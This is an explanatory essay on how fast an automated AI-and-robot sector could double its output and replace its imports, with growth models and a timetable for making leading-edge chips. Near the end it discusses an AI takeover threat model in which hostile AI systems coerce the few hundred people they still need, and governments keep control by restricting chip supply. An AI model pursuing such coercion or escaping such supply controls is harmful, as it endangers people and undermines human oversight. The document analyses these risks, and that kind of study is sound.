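In the interview, Cotra says she would expect the robot route to take longer if, over the next two or three years, general-purpose robotics stagnated or machines of any kind failed to take over more of the work in the AI supply chain. She would also like to know why robot hands are still poor. If someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the remaining problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows, but the delay could be much longer if nobody knows how to build one at any price.

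Lee would move his forecast earlier if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects. He doesn't think they need good hands, because reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned other machines, for example with bigger knobs. If robots bolted to the factory floor improved rapidly but companies still made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count progress in specialised robots as well.

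UBTECH's new plant in Liuzhou is the kind of growth Lee is watching for. But it is weak evidence against his forecast, because production figures don't measure how often the robots break down or how much useful work they do without help.

Cotra would most like someone to map the whole supply chain for AI and count the people it depends on. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. If the number is 30 million and halves every year, it would take about 15 years to fall to a thousand and another ten to reach zero. To reach zero in ten years, it would have to halve roughly every five months. Cotra doesn't predict such a steady decline, because she expects general-purpose robots to take over many jobs at about the same time. Repeating the count every year would show whether this was happening.

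### How soon an automated economy would double

Neither of these forecasts comes from a formal model. Binder's estimates do, but they count from the day AI and robots can do every job, and Binder thinks nobody knows whether AI that capable will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder's estimates therefore can't settle the disagreement between Cotra and Lee.

The simplest version of the model has an automated sector beside an ordinary economy that produces *Y* a year. Investors put a share *s* of that output into the sector every year. The sector also reinvests everything it makes, which by itself would enlarge its capital, *K*, at a rate *g*. So

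*yearly increase in K* = *gK* + *sY*

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*sY* ÷ *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

If a dollar of yearly output takes *k* dollars of capital, the sector produces as much as the ordinary economy when *K* = *kY*. Total output has then doubled. Substituting this into the equation above gives

*t* = (1 ÷ *g*) × ln(1 + *gk* ÷ *s*)

With *g* at 0.6, *k* at 3 and the investment share *s* at 13%, roughly the share of American output that now goes into physical capital, full self-sufficiency would take about 4.5 years. Cutting *s* to 0.1% lengthens this to only 12.5 years, because the sector soon produces most of its own new capital. Halving *g* to 0.3 while keeping *s* at 13% lengthens it to 6.9 years.

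In this model, output from the ordinary economy makes up all of the sector's new capital at first, but only about 7% when total output has doubled. The equation assumes that the sector can make everything it needs from the first day and that the outside contribution only helps it grow faster, so this fall is not evidence of rapid import substitution.

Suppose instead that 2% of all new capital has to come from outside, however large the sector gets. If the ordinary economy could turn 13% of its output into exactly the right inputs, it could meet this need for about six and a half years, by which time the sector would produce three and a half times as much as the ordinary economy. In practice, no economy could turn 13% of its output into advanced chips, but the example shows that total output could double twice while the sector still depended on imports.

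Binder's fuller model of the transition starts with the actual mix of American industries. It measures progress by the output of electricity and other utilities, because everything needs energy. The table shows how many years that output takes to reach each multiple of today's level, assuming no delay between paying for a plant and using it.

| Output of utilities | Plant runs its present hours | Plant runs around the clock |
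|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling takes longest because machinery is scarce at the start. Free robot labour would shorten it only from 4.3 years to 4.1, so the cost of replacing workers has little effect on the timing.

Building delays matter more. If new plant takes an average of four to six months to come into use, the round-the-clock figure rises from 2.4 years to about four. With a plausible savings rate as well, the first doubling takes about four to five years. Even if people save only 30% of output and the delay is a year, it takes less than seven years. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

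These times could be too short, because real companies would need time to install the AI and robots and learn to build with them. They could also be too long, because the economy may have moved a long way towards automation and machine-building by the time AI can do everything.

More importantly, the model holds foreign trade constant, so if the United States needs more lithography machines, its machinery industry in effect starts making them without taking any time to learn how. Binder's estimate of four or five years therefore covers growth but not the time needed to replace imports. The same is true of Forethought's one-year doubling time for robots. The person who shared Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum objected more broadly that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of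 how likely it is.

### A timetable for the last input

When imports would end depends on the input that takes the sector longest to learn to make. The table estimates how long this would take for leading-edge chips, starting from the day the sector has AI and robots that can do the work. The durations are guesses, based partly on what chip companies have achieved.

| Step | Can begin after | Years | Finished in year |
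|---|---|---|---|
| A. Build plants for mirrors, lasers and other precision parts | The start | 2 | 2 |
| B. Develop a working lithography machine | A | 5 | 7 |
| C. Build and install enough machines for a fab | B and D | 1 | 8 |
| D. Build a fab | The start | 3 | 3 |
| E. Learn to make pure silicon, photoresist and other materials | The start | 4 | 4 |
| F. Practise in the fab with imported machines | D | 3 | 6 |
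| G. Reach a good yield with the sector's own machines | C, E and F | 2 | 10 |
| H. Equip a second fab with machines that contain the sector's own chips | G | 2 | 12 |

The last step is needed because the first fab's machines would still contain bought chips. The sector couldn't be sure it had got rid of every import until it had built such machines with its own chips.

The steps would take 22 years if done one after another. The sector can do several at once, so it needs only 12 years, the length of the longest chain, A–B–C–G–H (the *critical path*). Finishing the fab or the materials a year early wouldn't change the total.

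Five years is optimistic for a lithography machine. If the machine took 13 years, as long as ASML needed to get from EUV prototypes to high-volume production, the sector would need 20 years in all, which happens to match Metzger and colleagues' lunar plan. AI might work much faster than ASML's engineers did, especially since it would know that the method works.

A sector that wanted growth but not the best technology could settle for an older kind of lithography. If this cut step B from five years to two, the whole project would take 10 years instead of 12. The project would save only two of those three years because the team would still be practising on imported machines when its own were ready.

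The average time to learn to make each input is a poor guide to how long full self-sufficiency would take, because that depends on the slowest input. Suppose the sector starts on all eight inputs in the earlier ranking at once, and needs one year for structural parts, two for actuators, three each for sensors and machine tools, four for steel, eight for magnets, seven for older chips and 12 for leading-edge chips. The average is five years. If AI then halves the time for everything except leading-edge chips, the average falls to three years and three months, but full self-sufficiency still takes 12 years.

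A real sector would need thousands of inputs, and any one of them could cause a delay. If it needed 1,000, and each had an independent 99% chance of being ready within ten years, the chance of all being ready by then would be about 0.004%. For a 90% chance of having everything, each input would need about a 99.99% chance. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the same AI would work on all the inputs and the sector could redesign its machines to avoid the worst ones. But it explains why someone could expect rapid progress on nearly every input and still think full self-sufficiency is a long way off.

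Something similar has happened in the economy as a whole. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that productivity in American private business would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. Better machines for the same tasks would have helped relatively little because the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, would have limited total output.

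A sector that doubles every year would also grow about 4,000-fold in twelve years, far more than its chip suppliers could support. In the earlier example, the sector needs all the world's advanced chip capacity after about eight years. For the remaining four years or so, it would have to grow no faster than its suppliers or find a way to use fewer chips. The problem would be worse at the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, where the economy can double every four to eight months, or 18 to 36 times in twelve years.

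### Why the sector might stop short

The last few imports may never be worth replacing. Suppose a sector adds $1 trillion of capacity a year and still buys 1% of it, for $10 billion. Making these inputs itself would require spending $100 billion on development and plant. At a 70% internal return, that $100 billion could earn $70 billion a year elsewhere in the sector, so the sector should keep buying even if the new plants cost nothing to run.

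Whether the sector should ever switch to making these inputs depends on what the $100 billion pays for. If nearly all of it goes to one-time development, switching becomes worthwhile after the sector has doubled three times, when it would otherwise be spending $80 billion a year on the inputs. If nearly all of it goes to plant that has to grow with the sector, growth doesn't raise the return on the investment, and the sector should wait until its internal return falls below 10%.

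The same reasoning applies to human labour. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then. But if robots already did 99% of the work and people were willing to do the rest at ordinary wages, the sector would have little commercial reason to automate the last 1% quickly.

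The sector's owners, or the government where it operates, might also want to keep the power to cut off its supplies, for example by requiring it to buy its AI chips from outside. Binder thinks a complete ban on automated industry would be hard to sustain, because production would move to places that allowed it and make them rich. Requiring the sector to buy one input from outside would slow growth much less as long as suppliers could meet demand, so governments might find it easier to agree on. Once chips ran short, the temptation to break this rule would be as strong as the temptation to break a complete ban.

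How much control people would keep also depends on how many of them the sector needed. Cotra and Lee discuss numbers from a thousand to tens of millions, and Cotra argues that the number affects the risk of an AI takeover. Hostile AI systems could hardly run a supply chain that needed a million unwilling people, but if they needed only a few hundred, they might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers. A sector slightly short of full self-sufficiency could therefore be nearly as dangerous as a fully self-sufficient one.

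The cheapest way for a sector to protect itself against sellers refusing to deliver may be to make only enough to maintain itself and buy the rest. In the chip example, it would make the million chips a year it needs for replacements and buy the 6 million it needs for growth. A refusal would then stop its growth, but the existing robots could keep working. The sector would have much less plant to build, but the reduction in what it had to learn would be much smaller, because even a small fab needs the same kinds of material, machine and know-how as a large one.
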